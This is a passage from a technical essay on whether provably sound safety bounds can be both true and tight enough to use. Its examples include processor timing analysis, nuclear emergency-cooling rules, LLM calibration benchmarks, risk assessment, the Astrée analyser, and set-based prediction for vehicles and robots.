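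Such a case is called a *timing anomaly*. *Timed Games for Computing Worst-Case Execution-Times* (2010) links anomalies to the one-way condition, stating that without them the running time is "in some sense monotonic". An analyst can then treat a cache that discards data at random as one that always misses, and can ignore the faster side of a branch in the program. Neither shortcut is safe on a processor with anomalies.

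Specialists in the field accepted a false assumption as the cautious one even though they could examine every instruction and circuit in the processor. Researchers have since found anomalies in quite simple processors too.

Engineers have several remedies, each with a drawback. Lundqvist and Stenström found that tracing the anomalies with known methods would take too much computation to be practical, so they proposed simple changes to the program that make anomalies impossible. Engineers can also choose a simpler processor. Anomalies don't occur in a processor that runs instructions strictly in order and has no cache, or in a cache that always discards whatever the program has gone longest without using.

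A third remedy is to start every run from a known worst state, by first emptying the cache and the processor's queue of instructions. But *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (2023), which applies the idea to control software, notes that this works only if anomalies are impossible. If they are possible, a run that starts with an empty cache may be faster than one that doesn't.

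The last remedy is to check every possible delay and keep the combination that gives the longest total. *Dynamic Priority Queue* (2012), which proposes a way for several processor cores to share one memory, explains that anomalies make this necessary. If the cores take turns in fixed time slots, there are few cases to check. In one of the paper's examples, two memory requests can start at only three different times. But designers rarely use fixed slots, because they are inefficient. If the next core is chosen at run time, the analyst has to check the whole range of delays.

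Even without anomalies, a sound bound on running time is higher than the true maximum. The excess is usually a few tens of percent for a single core, but it can be much greater when cores share a memory. Suppose a program computes for 1,000 cycles and reads the memory 100 times, at 10 cycles a read. Alone, it takes 2,000 cycles. If three other cores might each go first at every read, a read can take 40 cycles and the bound is 5,000. With seven other cores, the bound is 9,000. If the other cores seldom use the memory, the program still takes about 2,000 cycles.

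### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, the cooling water escapes, and an emergency system has to refill the core before the fuel overheats. Nobody can test this by breaking pipes in working reactors, so regulators depend on calculations. The American rules date to January 1974, according to a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under one part, 10 CFR 50.46, the calculation had to show that the metal tubes holding the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and that no more than 17% of their thickness would oxidize. Another part, Appendix K, prescribed assumptions for the calculation, such as that the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power.

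The Appendix K bounds seem to have held. When the NRC revised the rule, it said in the Federal Register (1988) that research since 1974 had confirmed that Appendix K was highly conservative, and that real temperatures would be much lower than calculated. The first full-scale test of whether emergency water would bypass the core found more margin than small-scale tests had suggested. The evidence comes from experiments and better calculations, because a large break is so unlikely that there has been little chance to compare the bounds with real accidents.

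This is good evidence for Ammann's side. The NRC wrote that the large safety margins "served the public well in 1974 when there was great uncertainty" about how the emergency systems would perform. Engineers had a usable bound on the fuel's temperature about fourteen years before the NRC thought the science was good enough to allow realistic predictions instead.

But Appendix K's list of acceptable formulas included an unsound one, by Dougall and Rohsenow, for how quickly heat passes from the fuel tubes to the coolant. Later research found that under some conditions the formula gives too high a rate, which makes the fuel look cooler than it would be. The 1988 rule took the formula off the list, but plants with approved models could keep using it because the NRC judged that conservative assumptions elsewhere in those models more than made up for the error.

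The NRC knew this because it had compared the approved models with its own best-estimate computer programs, which aim to predict what would really happen. Showing that the bound still held therefore required a good prediction. The three-step argument for over-approximation depends on every part of the model being sound, but here the bound held because large excess conservatism in some parts offset an error in another.

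A bound like this can fail when somebody removes the excess conservatism. The NRC therefore ruled that if a plant changed its model in a way that lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more, the plant could no longer use the formula under conditions where the formula erred. It also required plants to add up the sizes of their errors and corrections without letting them cancel. If one error raised the calculated temperature by 40°F and another lowered it by 40°F, the plant had to report a change of 80°F within thirty days. The NRC believed that a large error in either direction raised doubts about the whole model.

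In explaining the 1988 change, the NRC also described how a true bound can mislead. The old methods did not show what would happen in a real accident, so they could lead to worse designs and operating procedures. The emergency equipment best suited to the calculated accident may not be the best for the real one. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which coolant escaped through a stuck valve, regulators asked for more realistic models of small breaks, which are more likely than large ones but didn't set the limits in the licensing calculations. One commenter on the proposed rule objected that there was nothing wrong with large margins and that the change was only about saving money. The NRC replied that unnecessary margins can use up resources that would do more for safety elsewhere.

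Since 1988, plants have been able to choose between the old assumptions and a realistic model with an estimate of its uncertainty. The limits of 2,200°F and 17% stayed the same (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1988), but a plant using the new option has to show that it will very probably stay within them. For temperature, the NRC accepted the 95th percentile, which the true temperature should exceed only 5% of the time. It conceded that the calculations were too complicated for any fully rigorous mathematical method to establish that probability. Plants that take this option rely on experts to judge how wrong the model might be.

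### Ranges that people judge

Experts tend to make such ranges too narrow, even in physics. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, compared old measurements with the best modern values. If the error bars had been right, only 2% of the modern values would have fallen outside the old 98% ranges. For 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% did. In seven other groups, each with 14 to 40 estimates, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

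The speed of light is the best-known case of a stated error that was too small. In 1941 the recommended value was 299,776 kilometres a second, with a stated error of 4. The true value is about 299,792, so the recommendation was off by four times its stated error. Physicists of that period understood the theory of measurement error very well, but they had no way to include instrument faults they hadn't discovered, so the stated error left out a cause of error.

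In experiments, people also give ranges that are too narrow. CCSP (2008), a draft report for the US Climate Change Science Program, reviews studies in which ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time missed it 5% to 50% of the time. Ranges meant to contain the truth half the time usually contained it 20% to 40% of the time. When people give 90% ranges, often only about half contain the answer.

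Past errors can help correct overconfident bounds. Shlyakhter (1994) studied measurements, national population projections and forecasts of US energy use, and found experts overconfident in all three. He proposed replacing the bell curve for large errors with an exponential curve whose slope is based on past errors. Under a bell curve, the chance of an error more than three times the stated standard error is about 0.3%, and the chance of one more than five times is less than one in a million. Under an exponential curve with a slope of 1, these chances are 5% and 0.7%. A range meant to miss the true value 0.7% of the time then has to be nearly twice as wide as the bell curve suggests.

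### Ranges from language models

If AI systems help build world models, they will propose many of the ranges, so it matters how often those ranges contain the true value. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small models on FermiEval, a benchmark of rough estimates such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models for statistics about health, personality and jobs. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked for numbers that later appeared in the news and let the models search older articles first.

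Three later tests are closer to scientific work. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models artificial data and asked how strongly one variable affected another. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), models forecast the results of machine-learning experiments. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026), models read clinical trial plans and predicted how much the treated patients would differ from the others.

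| Test | How often the range should contain the truth | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 62% to 79%, depending on the model |
| Leban and colleagues | 95% | 39% over all models |
| *Predictive Credit* | 80% | 46% to 54%, depending on the information given |
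| Koyun | 90% | 58% to 70%, depending on the model |

The models in these tests range from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6 Astra, so the fault has lasted through several generations. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company. But in the test by Leban and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the truth only 46% of the time, although it had the best overall score on the more realistic of the two exams.

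None of these tests asked for a limit that the truth could never pass, which is what a safety proof needs. Epstein and colleagues came closest, because they asked for ranges at confidence levels up to 99.8%. The ranges contained the truth about equally often at every level. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time at the 90% confidence level, 59% at the 95% level and 64% at the 99% level. The paper suggests that a model reasons as if it could see only a slice of the possible answers and neglects the extremes.

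Leban and colleagues found that models often made a fair prediction and then put a false bound around it, which bears on whether bounding is easier than predicting. In 72% of the cases where a range missed the truth, the model's best estimate was within about 25% of the right answer, and the range was too narrow. The comparison is a little unfair, since an estimate can count as good without being exact, while a range has to contain the truth. Still, the models needed no further knowledge of the subject to give a true range in these cases. If all of these ranges had been 2.7 times as wide, only about half would have contained the truth.

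The ranges contained the truth 79% of the time with clean data, but only 29% of the time with the noisiest measurements. The models widened their ranges for noisy data, but not enough. *Predictive Credit* reports a similar pattern in one experiment, where the ranges roughly doubled in width but the share that contained the truth rose only from 59% to 61%. More reasoning time didn't reliably help either. Hobor and colleagues found that it widened the ranges without making them contain the truth more often, and that letting models search the web made some of the most accurate models worse.

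Epstein and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues both corrected their ranges with conformal prediction, the method described earlier that sets a margin from past errors. The corrected ranges contained the truth about as often as intended. The method needs past questions with known answers that resemble the new ones. Koyun tested how much this resemblance matters, using a simpler statistical model with corrected 90% ranges. The ranges contained the truth 91% of the time for trials like those used in the correction and 87% of the time for later trials. When Koyun tested on an area of medicine that had been left out of the data entirely, the figure was between 77% and 95%, depending on the area.

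The corrected ranges were also very wide, averaging 60 percentage points, compared with 23 for the language models' own ranges. A range that wide would often not show whether a drug helps or harms.

### The virus test

A correction that widens a range can't add something missing from the model. This matters for the virus example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one of the clearest cases of a bound that seems to need little knowledge. Under Ammann's rule, a virus can't infect people if none of its proteins can get it into a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface.

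Influenza is a good test because it is known to infect people. The virus attaches to sialic acid, a sugar at the ends of chains that hang from the proteins and fats on the surface of human cells. A program that takes its list of surface proteins from the human genome and models each one from its genetic sequence would miss this sugar, because cells build it with enzymes and no gene encodes it directly. The program could then find that no influenza protein attaches to any human protein, and classify the virus as harmless.

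The engineers might try to be more cautious by counting even very weak attachments as dangerous. The rule already rejects some useful gene therapies, and this change would reject more of them. It would still miss influenza, because influenza attaches to surface sugars, which aren't on the list, just as widening the pump's ranges didn't cover the power surge. Any virologist could suggest adding surface sugars to the list, and the rule would then catch influenza.

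Checking one pair of proteins at a time could miss HIV, which usually has to attach to two different human proteins, one after the other, before it can enter a cell. If the program checks whether each pair is enough for entry, it may find that neither is. Ammann's sketch models a small patch of the cell's surface around each pair, so a modeller could avoid this problem by including the second protein and the sugars in that patch. Ammann also suggests a broader screen for whether a protein binds at all, which should catch HIV.

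Ammann is right that the rule requires far less knowledge than a simulation of the body, and it requires no forecast of how ill anyone will get. But it does require knowing every kind of thing a virus can attach to, and whether a virus can use several at once. For natural viruses, researchers can test the rule against the hundreds known to infect people and see which ones it misses. This test is weaker for a virus designed by an AI system, which might enter cells in a way that no known virus does.

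### Where bounds have held

The bounds with the best record are those people could check against something other than their own sense of caution. Timing bounds hold on processors that engineers chose or changed to rule out anomalies. Engineers can trade some of a processor's speed for a design that is easier to analyse, but nobody can redesign the weather or the human immune system to meet the one-way condition.

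The reactor bounds held because engineers had years of experiments to test their margin and could overestimate the fuel's temperature by a lot and still run the plants, although at some cost. The margin then covered a mistake that nobody knew about in 1974, because the mistake affected a quantity already in the model and extra caution about that quantity could outweigh it. No margin on the fuel's temperature would have covered a kind of accident that the rules didn't consider.

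Judged ranges do well when people face the same kind of question repeatedly and soon learn the answer. The standard example is weather forecasters. Those with several years' experience of giving probabilities are quite well calibrated, which means it rains on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. Most other people in such studies are not well calibrated. Forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, but an engineer who sets a limit on a rare disaster may never find out.

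A true bound can therefore be much easier to get than a good prediction when the modeller knows the routes to harm and can tolerate overestimating them. The 1974 reactor rules are the best example. When either condition is missing, the record of experts and language models gives little reason to trust a bound just because its author meant it to be cautious.

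## Evidence on whether bounds that hold are tight enough to use

The 1974 reactor rules worked partly because the plants could still run when the calculation greatly overstated the fuel's temperature. Many systems have less margin, so true bounds may be too loose to allow useful plans. How often this happens varies widely between fields. Engineers have proved large pieces of aircraft software free of whole classes of error, while a cautious robot in a crowd may have no path its planner can accept.

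### Caution that multiplies

Risk estimates often multiply several uncertain quantities. For a toxic site, these might be how much of a chemical is in the water, how much water a person drinks, how many years they drink it, and how strongly the chemical causes cancer. A cautious assessor might set each at its 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of cases exceed. The resulting estimate is much higher than the 95th percentile of the overall risk, even though each input is only at its own 95th percentile.

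Suppose the four quantities are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve, and that all four curves have the same standard deviation σ. The 95th percentile of each logarithm is 1.645σ above the middle. Multiplying the quantities adds their logarithms, so the cautious product is 4 × 1.645σ = 6.58σ above the middle. But high and low values partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √4 × σ = 2σ. The cautious product is therefore 3.29 standard deviations up, at about the 99.95th percentile. For n such quantities the figure is 1.645 × √n:

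| Quantities set at their 95th percentile | Standard deviations above the middle | Share of cases that exceed the product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 9 | 4.94 | 1 in 2.5 million |

If four quantities each have a 95th percentile three times their median, multiplying those 95th percentiles gives 3⁴ = 81 times the median of the product. The product's true 95th percentile is only 3² = 9 times its median, so the cautious estimate of it is nine times too high. Setting each quantity at about its 79th percentile would have been enough.

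*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* works out, for the general case, how conservatism compounds when lognormal inputs are multiplied. The effect depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties, and the percentile the assessor picks. If one input is far more uncertain than the rest, it dominates the product and little compounding occurs. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) also found the effect dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

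Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that clean-ups under Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic sites, protected people far more than the Environmental Protection Agency's own criteria required. The agency wanted the cancer risk after a clean-up to be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, with no more than 5 to 10% of the people who might be exposed facing a higher risk. But its guidance told assessors to combine cautious assumptions in a way that overshot this target.

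Viscusi and colleagues (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, found that the EPA's cautious input values gave risk estimates 27 times as high as average values did across 141 Superfund sites. With average values, over 40% of the sites that needed a clean-up would have moved into the range where one was optional. The comparison changed only three inputs: the concentration of the chemicals, how long people were exposed, and how much they swallowed. Setting each of these at three times its average is enough to give a factor of 27. The result shows how much ordinary caution about a few inputs can raise an estimate, but not that the EPA was wrong, because an average isn't the right standard for a safety limit.

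*The Perils of Prudence* adds that assessors made many such choices in one assessment and presented them as technical, although they were partly policy choices. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how much caution went into it.

One remedy is to put probabilities into the model so that the calculation can use the fact that extremes rarely coincide, but this requires knowing how the quantities are related. If they all rise and fall together, the cautious product is the 95th percentile. If nobody knows how they are related, we can still say that the product can exceed this value only if at least one quantity exceeds its limit, which has a probability of at most 4 × 5% = 20%. So the cautious product is at the 99.95th percentile if the quantities are independent, but without that knowledge it is guaranteed only to be at or above the 80th. Using a cautious value for each input can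 therefore produce an estimate that is much too high for one purpose and a surprisingly weak guarantee for another.

A loose bound may still be enough to show that a product is safe. *Aggregate Consumer Exposure and Risk Assessment in the EU*, which studied an additive in consumer products, describes the usual tiered approach. Assessors start with crude, cautious assumptions and refine the inputs only if the product isn't safe under those assumptions. Most of the scientific work then goes to the cases where the crude bound is too loose to show safety.

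### Aircraft software with no false alarms

The best evidence that a sound bound can be tight comes from Astrée, a program that checks other programs for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, or producing a number too large to store. Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building it in 2001 to meet a need at Airbus.

Astrée uses abstract interpretation, the Cousots' method described earlier. It gives an alarm if its description of a variable includes a value that would cause an error. The descriptions are sound, so if there are no alarms, the program has no run-time errors. But a description that bounds a variable too loosely may include error-causing values the program never produces, and Astrée then gives a false alarm.

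Suppose a program sets a flag when a measured speed is zero, and later divides by the speed only if the flag is off. The division is always safe. An analyser that stores only a range for the speed, such as 0 to 300, does not record how the flag depends on the speed, so it gives a false alarm.

Somebody has to check each alarm by reading the code, which Cousot (2007) calls "extremely costly". Cousot sees the whole problem as choosing abstractions that yield few or no alarms.

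#### How the alarms went away

The group first proved a smaller program free of run-time errors in June 2002. It then turned to the flight-control code of the Airbus A340. According to lecture slides by Mauborgne, this code had about 10,000 global variables, large arrays and much more complicated arithmetic than the smaller program. The analyser that had worked on the smaller program gave about 1,200 false alarms on the A340 code. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, published in 2003, reports that a series of new abstractions cut the number to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the code.

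Each abstraction preserved information that separate ranges lose:

- **Decision trees** store a separate range for each setting of a flag. In the example above, the range for the speed when the flag is off doesn't include zero, so the alarm disappears.
- **Octagons** store limits on the sum and difference of two variables. If one counter always runs between 0 and 10 places ahead of another, an octagon records this, while two separate ranges may allow a difference of 99.
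- **Ellipsoids** bound the output of digital filters, which smooth the signals from sensors.
- **Abstractions for rounding errors** bound the slow drift of a value that the program updates again and again.

Ten thousand variables form about 50 million pairs, so the group used octagons only on small sets of related variables instead of tracking every pair.

The filters show most clearly why somebody had to invent a new shape. A typical filter calculates each output from the last two outputs and a new input:

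new output = 1.5 × last output − 0.7 × the one before + input

Suppose every input lies between −1 and 1 and the filter starts at zero. The minus sign makes the earlier outputs partly cancel, so the output stays within about ±9.3. A calculation with ranges loses this cancellation, just as in the wrapping effect. If the outputs so far lie within ±M, the new range is ±(1.5M + 0.7M + 1), which is always wider than ±M. After ten steps the range exceeds ±500. Cousot (2003), in slides on *ASTRÉE*, states that no interval or octagon is stable for such a filter, and that the simplest stable shape is an ellipsoid.

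To see why it works, call the last output x and the one before it y, and consider the quantity

q = x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y²

With no input, each step multiplies q by exactly 0.7, so √q shrinks to about 84% of its value. An input of at most 1 adds at most 1 to √q. Once √q is at or below 1 ÷ (1 − 0.837), or about 6.1, it stays there. The states that satisfy this limit form an ellipse, and the largest output anywhere in it is about 13.8. This bound is about 50% above the true maximum of 9.3, but it doesn't grow, and it is easily tight enough to prove that the number fits in the computer's memory.

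ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 Astrée automatically proved that the A340's primary flight-control software had no run-time errors. It analysed the 132,000 lines of code in 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* reports that a later analysis of 380,000 lines of much more complex software took ten and a half hours and also gave no false alarms. The method eventually covered a family of Airbus programs of up to a million lines.

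#### The experts behind it

The proof took expert judgement, though nobody had to predict what the pilots or the weather would do. Researchers had to notice that the alarms came from filters, know that an ellipse would be stable, and prove that the new abstraction was sound even with rounding errors. Airbus engineers did part of the work too. Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the user has to fine-tune the analysis to eliminate the last few false alarms. In another paper, Delmas and Souyris describe specialising the tool first to a family of programs and then to each program in it, with close cooperation between its makers and users. Kastner (2010) also concludes that reaching zero false alarms takes both a precise analyser and annotations from the user.

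A bad choice of abstraction does much less harm here than a bad choice of range does in a world model. If a researcher picks the wrong shape, the analyser gives more alarms but doesn't miss an error, so people can experiment freely with shapes. But a wrong annotation about the outside world can make the analyser prove something false, for example if an engineer writes that a sensor's signal stays between −1 and 1 when it can reach 3.

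Astrée's tight bounds also don't carry over to programs in general. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) says that Astrée accepts a large class of programs but can't analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. To analyse parallel programs, researchers had to build an extended prototype with new abstractions.

Hatfield-Dodds doubted that sound world models could be tight enough to use. People had the same doubt about sound analysers for large programs long before, and *AstréeA*, which describes a later extension of the Astrée analyser, says Astrée disproved it. That is fair for flight-control code, where the whole system is written down and the specification is narrow. The specification covers only run-time errors, so a program that meets it can still steer an aircraft badly. For a world model of people and institutions, Astrée's success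 shows that hopelessly loose bounds in a first attempt don't prove tight ones impossible, but it doesn't supply the new abstractions needed to tighten them.

### Road users who may do anything legal

Self-driving cars share the road with people whose next move nobody can deduce from source code. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed *set-based prediction* to handle this. The software calculates every place each road user could reach by moving in a physically possible and legal way, rather than guessing what they will do. The car has to stay out of all those places.

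These sets become large within seconds. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at the speed limit of 14 metres a second, about 50 kilometres an hour, and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. After one second it will have gone between 10 and 14 metres. After four seconds it will have gone between about 12 metres, if it braked to a stop, and 56 metres, if it kept its speed, so the set is about 44 metres long and nearly useless as a forecast.

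But a driver behind needs only the near edge of the set, where the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. If both cars have the same speed and braking ability and the one behind reacts within half a second, a gap of a little over 7 metres is enough to avoid a collision. The bound is loose across the rest of the set, but that doesn't affect the gap the driver needs.

Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and colleagues (2020), in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence, built a safety layer on this idea. It works with any planner, including one based on machine learning, and repeats these steps while the car drives:

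1. The planner proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The software calculates the sets of places that other road users could legally occupy.
3. It looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop in the lane, that branches off from the start of the proposed path and stays clear of those sets.
4. If it finds one, the car follows the first part of the new path. If it doesn't, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it verified in the previous round.

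This is close to the backup controller in Dalrymple's thesis. Each proof covers only the few seconds until the car has stopped somewhere safe, so the sets have little time to grow.

The study tested the layer on critical situations recorded in real city traffic, including a left turn at a junction and a jaywalking pedestrian. The car followed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. This is strong evidence that the layer can correct a terrible planner, but weaker evidence about tightness, because a small number of recorded scenes can't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily in a year of driving.

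#### What the word "legal" contributes

On a two-lane road, an oncoming car could swerve across the centre line at any moment. If the sets included this swerve, they would cover the autonomous car's lane whenever another car approached. No plan for using the road would pass, not even one that involved stopping, because the oncoming car could hit a stationary one. Assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules removes the swerve from the sets and makes the bound tight enough for driving.

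Assuming that other road users follow traffic rules makes the bound false some of the time, because people do swerve. Pek and colleagues therefore promise only "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others follow the rules. When the software sees a road user break a rule, it stops assuming that they will follow that rule and calculates a larger set. This helps with a pedestrian who has already stepped into the road, but not with a driver who crosses into the car's lane a metre before impact.

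The traffic rules supply a bound that physics alone can't. Lawmakers write the rules, but the modeller must translate them into mathematics and choose how much compliance to assume, for example that drivers keep to the speed limit or that they exceed it by at most 20%.

*Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2021) extended the sets to include road users that the car can't see, such as a cyclist who might be behind a parked van. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) used set-based prediction to check lane changes and let a learning system choose only among those verified as safe. A fail-safe controller took over when there were none. In tests based on recorded motorway traffic, the system caused no collisions during or after training.

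### The robot that stops in a crowd

A crowd has no lanes or traffic lights. Suppose a robot 1 metre wide wants to pass between two people who are standing 4 metres apart. Each person takes up half a metre and can walk at 1.5 metres a second in any direction. The gap that is certain to stay open after t seconds is

4 − 0.5 − 2 × 1.5t = 3.5 − 3t metres

After 0.83 seconds the gap is narrower than the robot. If the robot needs two seconds to get through, no proof that relies on the gap staying open can succeed. With people on all sides, the same is true of every gap.

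*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named this the *freezing robot problem*. Once a scene is complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours, even though a usable path normally exists. The paper's planners used probabilities instead of sets, but in both cases the uncertainty about each person's position grows with time until it fills the available space.

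Trautman and Krause argue that this problem arises because forecasts ignore how people respond to the robot. Sharpening the prediction for each person or artificially capping its uncertainty, as earlier researchers had tried, doesn't address that cause. If a line of people walks shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, even a perfect forecast of where each would walk if the robot weren't there leaves no gap. In reality, the people and the robot would each give way a little. Their model therefore predicts everyone's movements together, including how people respond to the robot. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, it chose paths about as good as those the pedestrians had taken, and sometimes better.

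The bounds here are loose because they leave out a link between two quantities, as with the pump and its alarm. But this link is a fact about human behaviour, and Trautman and Krause learned it from data as a tendency. A sound model would need a stronger rule, such as that people always step aside when they have a second to do so, and someone looking at a phone would break that rule.

Like the cars, a robot could move slowly and ensure only that it can stop before it touches anybody. That would let it edge forward, but the specification is weaker, since somebody might still walk into it. This compromise works well in traffic because a stationary car is usually safe and there are laws for deciding who is at fault in a collision, but a robot that keeps stopping in a hospital corridor may be blocking a bed.

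### Measured gaps between lower and upper probabilities

Most of these examples are a success or a failure for one kind of system. Gracia and Lahijanian measured tightness more directly in their 2025 paper by comparing interval models with set-valued ones, which keep track of where each portion of the noise can lead. For each region of a system's state space, they calculated the lower and upper probabilities of staying safe and, where there was a goal, reaching it. The gap between these is zero for a perfect bound and 1 for a vacuous one. The table gives the average gap and the total time to build and solve each model on a single processor core:

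| System | States | Noise cells | Gap, interval model | Gap, set-valued model | Minutes, interval | Minutes, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, two variables | 901 | 145 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Vehicle, two variables | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 19.3 | 5.1 |
| Vehicle, three variables | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 | 0.558 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Vehicle, three variables | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 13.3 | 27.9 |
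| Temperature in four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.9 | 7.4 |

The set-valued model gave tighter bounds every time, and for the four rooms its gap was about a seventh as wide. It took longer on the larger systems, but never more than half an hour.

These differences are large enough to decide whether a plan passes. Suppose the specification allows at most a 5% chance that the four rooms leave their safe temperatures. Averaged over 100 starting points, the upper bound on that chance was 14.3% with the interval model and 2.5% with the set-valued model, so only the second meets the limit. In simulations, the rooms practically never left their safe temperatures.

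The vehicle with three variables was harder. With 101 noise cells, the average bounds on its chance of success were 0.479 to 0.972 from the interval model and 0.707 to 0.963 from the set-valued model. The policy from the set-valued model also did slightly better in simulations, succeeding 90.9% of the time compared with 88.0% for the policy from the interval model. But if the specification required a 90% chance of success, both lower bounds would be too low to show that the vehicle met it.

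Across the benchmarks, the simulated success rate was closer to the upper bound on the probability of success than to the lower bound. A safety proof depends on the lower bound, so most of the looseness was in the bound that causes useful plans to be rejected.

Everything in these tests was known exactly, including the equations and the noise distribution, so all the looseness in the bounds came from the calculation. Dividing the same noise into 101 cells instead of 37 raised the set-valued model's lower probability for the harder vehicle from 0.411 to 0.707.

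### When refinement is certain to work

Gracia and Lahijanian's 2026 paper defines a condition, *vanishing ambiguity*, under which using finer regions eventually makes a loose bound tight.

The condition concerns how much the distributions within each of the model's credal sets differ. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Moving a probability of 0.2 by 3 degrees, for example, counts as 0.6. The model's ambiguity is the largest Wasserstein distance between any two distributions in the same credal set. If the ambiguity shrinks to zero as the regions and noise cells get smaller, the lower and upper probabilities both converge to the best probability that any controller could achieve.

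An engineer chooses a tolerance, such as 0.02. A program builds a model, calculates the two probabilities, and repeats this with finer regions if the gap between them is larger than the tolerance. Under vanishing ambiguity, the program always stops after finitely many rounds, and its controller is within the tolerance of the best possible one.

Set-valued models built from reachable sets meet the condition, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose there is one variable, every region and noise cell has width h, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the cap on how strongly the next state depends on the present state and the noise. The reachable set for one region and one noise cell is then at most 2Lh wide. The regions it touches can stick out by at most h at each end. The adversary can therefore move a portion of probability by at most

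2Lh + 2h = 2h(L + 1)

which goes to zero with h. Interval models have no such limit, because nothing ties a portion of probability to the noise that produced it. That is how their bounds can stay at 0 and 1 for ever.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The engineer knows the equations and the noise distribution exactly. The noise is independent from step to step and stays within a bounded range.
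- There are finitely many actions, and the task has a fixed time limit.
- The safe area is bounded, and the borders of the regions that matter to the task have no volume.
- The probability of the next state is spread out, with an upper limit on its density, so no single exact state has a positive probability of coming next.
- The equations have a Lipschitz constant, so small changes in the state or the noise can't cause sudden jumps.

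Some ordinary machines fall outside these conditions. If the state includes the outdoor temperature, a thermostat that cuts the heating when it's above 20 degrees outside makes the room's next temperature jump at that threshold. A valve that doesn't move on 1% of days puts a positive probability on a single state. Refinement may still work for such systems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because Gracia and Lahijanian prove only that vanishing ambiguity is sufficient.

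In one test, a controller had 20 steps to bring a temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees while keeping it between 19 and 22. After eight rounds of refinement, with 1,280 states and 256 noise cells, the set-valued model's gap was within 2%. The interval model's gap didn't improve.

The number of rounds may be finite but still too large, since the theorem gives no rate at which the gap closes. In a system with ten variables, halving every region's width along each variable produces 1,024 times as many regions.

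### Two sources of looseness

An engineer whose bound is too loose can divide the excess into two parts:

bound − truth = (bound − best bound that the known facts allow) + (best bound that the known facts allow − truth)

A better calculation can remove the first part. Only new facts about the system can remove the second.

The digital filter's limit of 13.8, which came from an ellipse, has both kinds of excess. If the engineers know only that the inputs lie between −1 and 1, no sound limit can be below about 9.3, because some sequence of such inputs produces an output that high. The difference of 4.5 comes from the calculation, and a more elaborate shape could remove it. If the sensor never actually sends anything beyond ±0.5, the true maximum is about 4.6, and the remaining excess of 4.7 comes from not knowing the sensor's narrower range. A more elaborate shape can't remove this excess,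 but the sensor's data sheet might give the range.

For the cooling pump, all the excess comes from missing knowledge. Robust value iteration found the exact worst case that fits the ranges, so the bound can fall only if somebody measures the pump and narrows those ranges.

Bounds are often loose because of both missing information and the method used to calculate them. DARSY, a program that builds interval models from samples, produced tighter bounds when it had more data, and also when it grouped regions without new data. In the Superfund assessments, better arithmetic could remove much of the compounding of conservative assumptions, but only if someone could show that the inputs were independent.

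Engineers can find out which part is larger by trying another representation of the same facts. They can also search for a behaviour that the facts allow and that comes close to the bound, such as the worst sequence of inputs to the filter. If they find one, the calculation is already nearly as tight as it can be.

When engineers can't find a strict limit, they can sometimes impose one. No study of people's habits in a warehouse would strictly limit where they might walk, but a fence can keep them at least 4 metres from the robot, whatever they intend. The engineers then need to know only about the fence.
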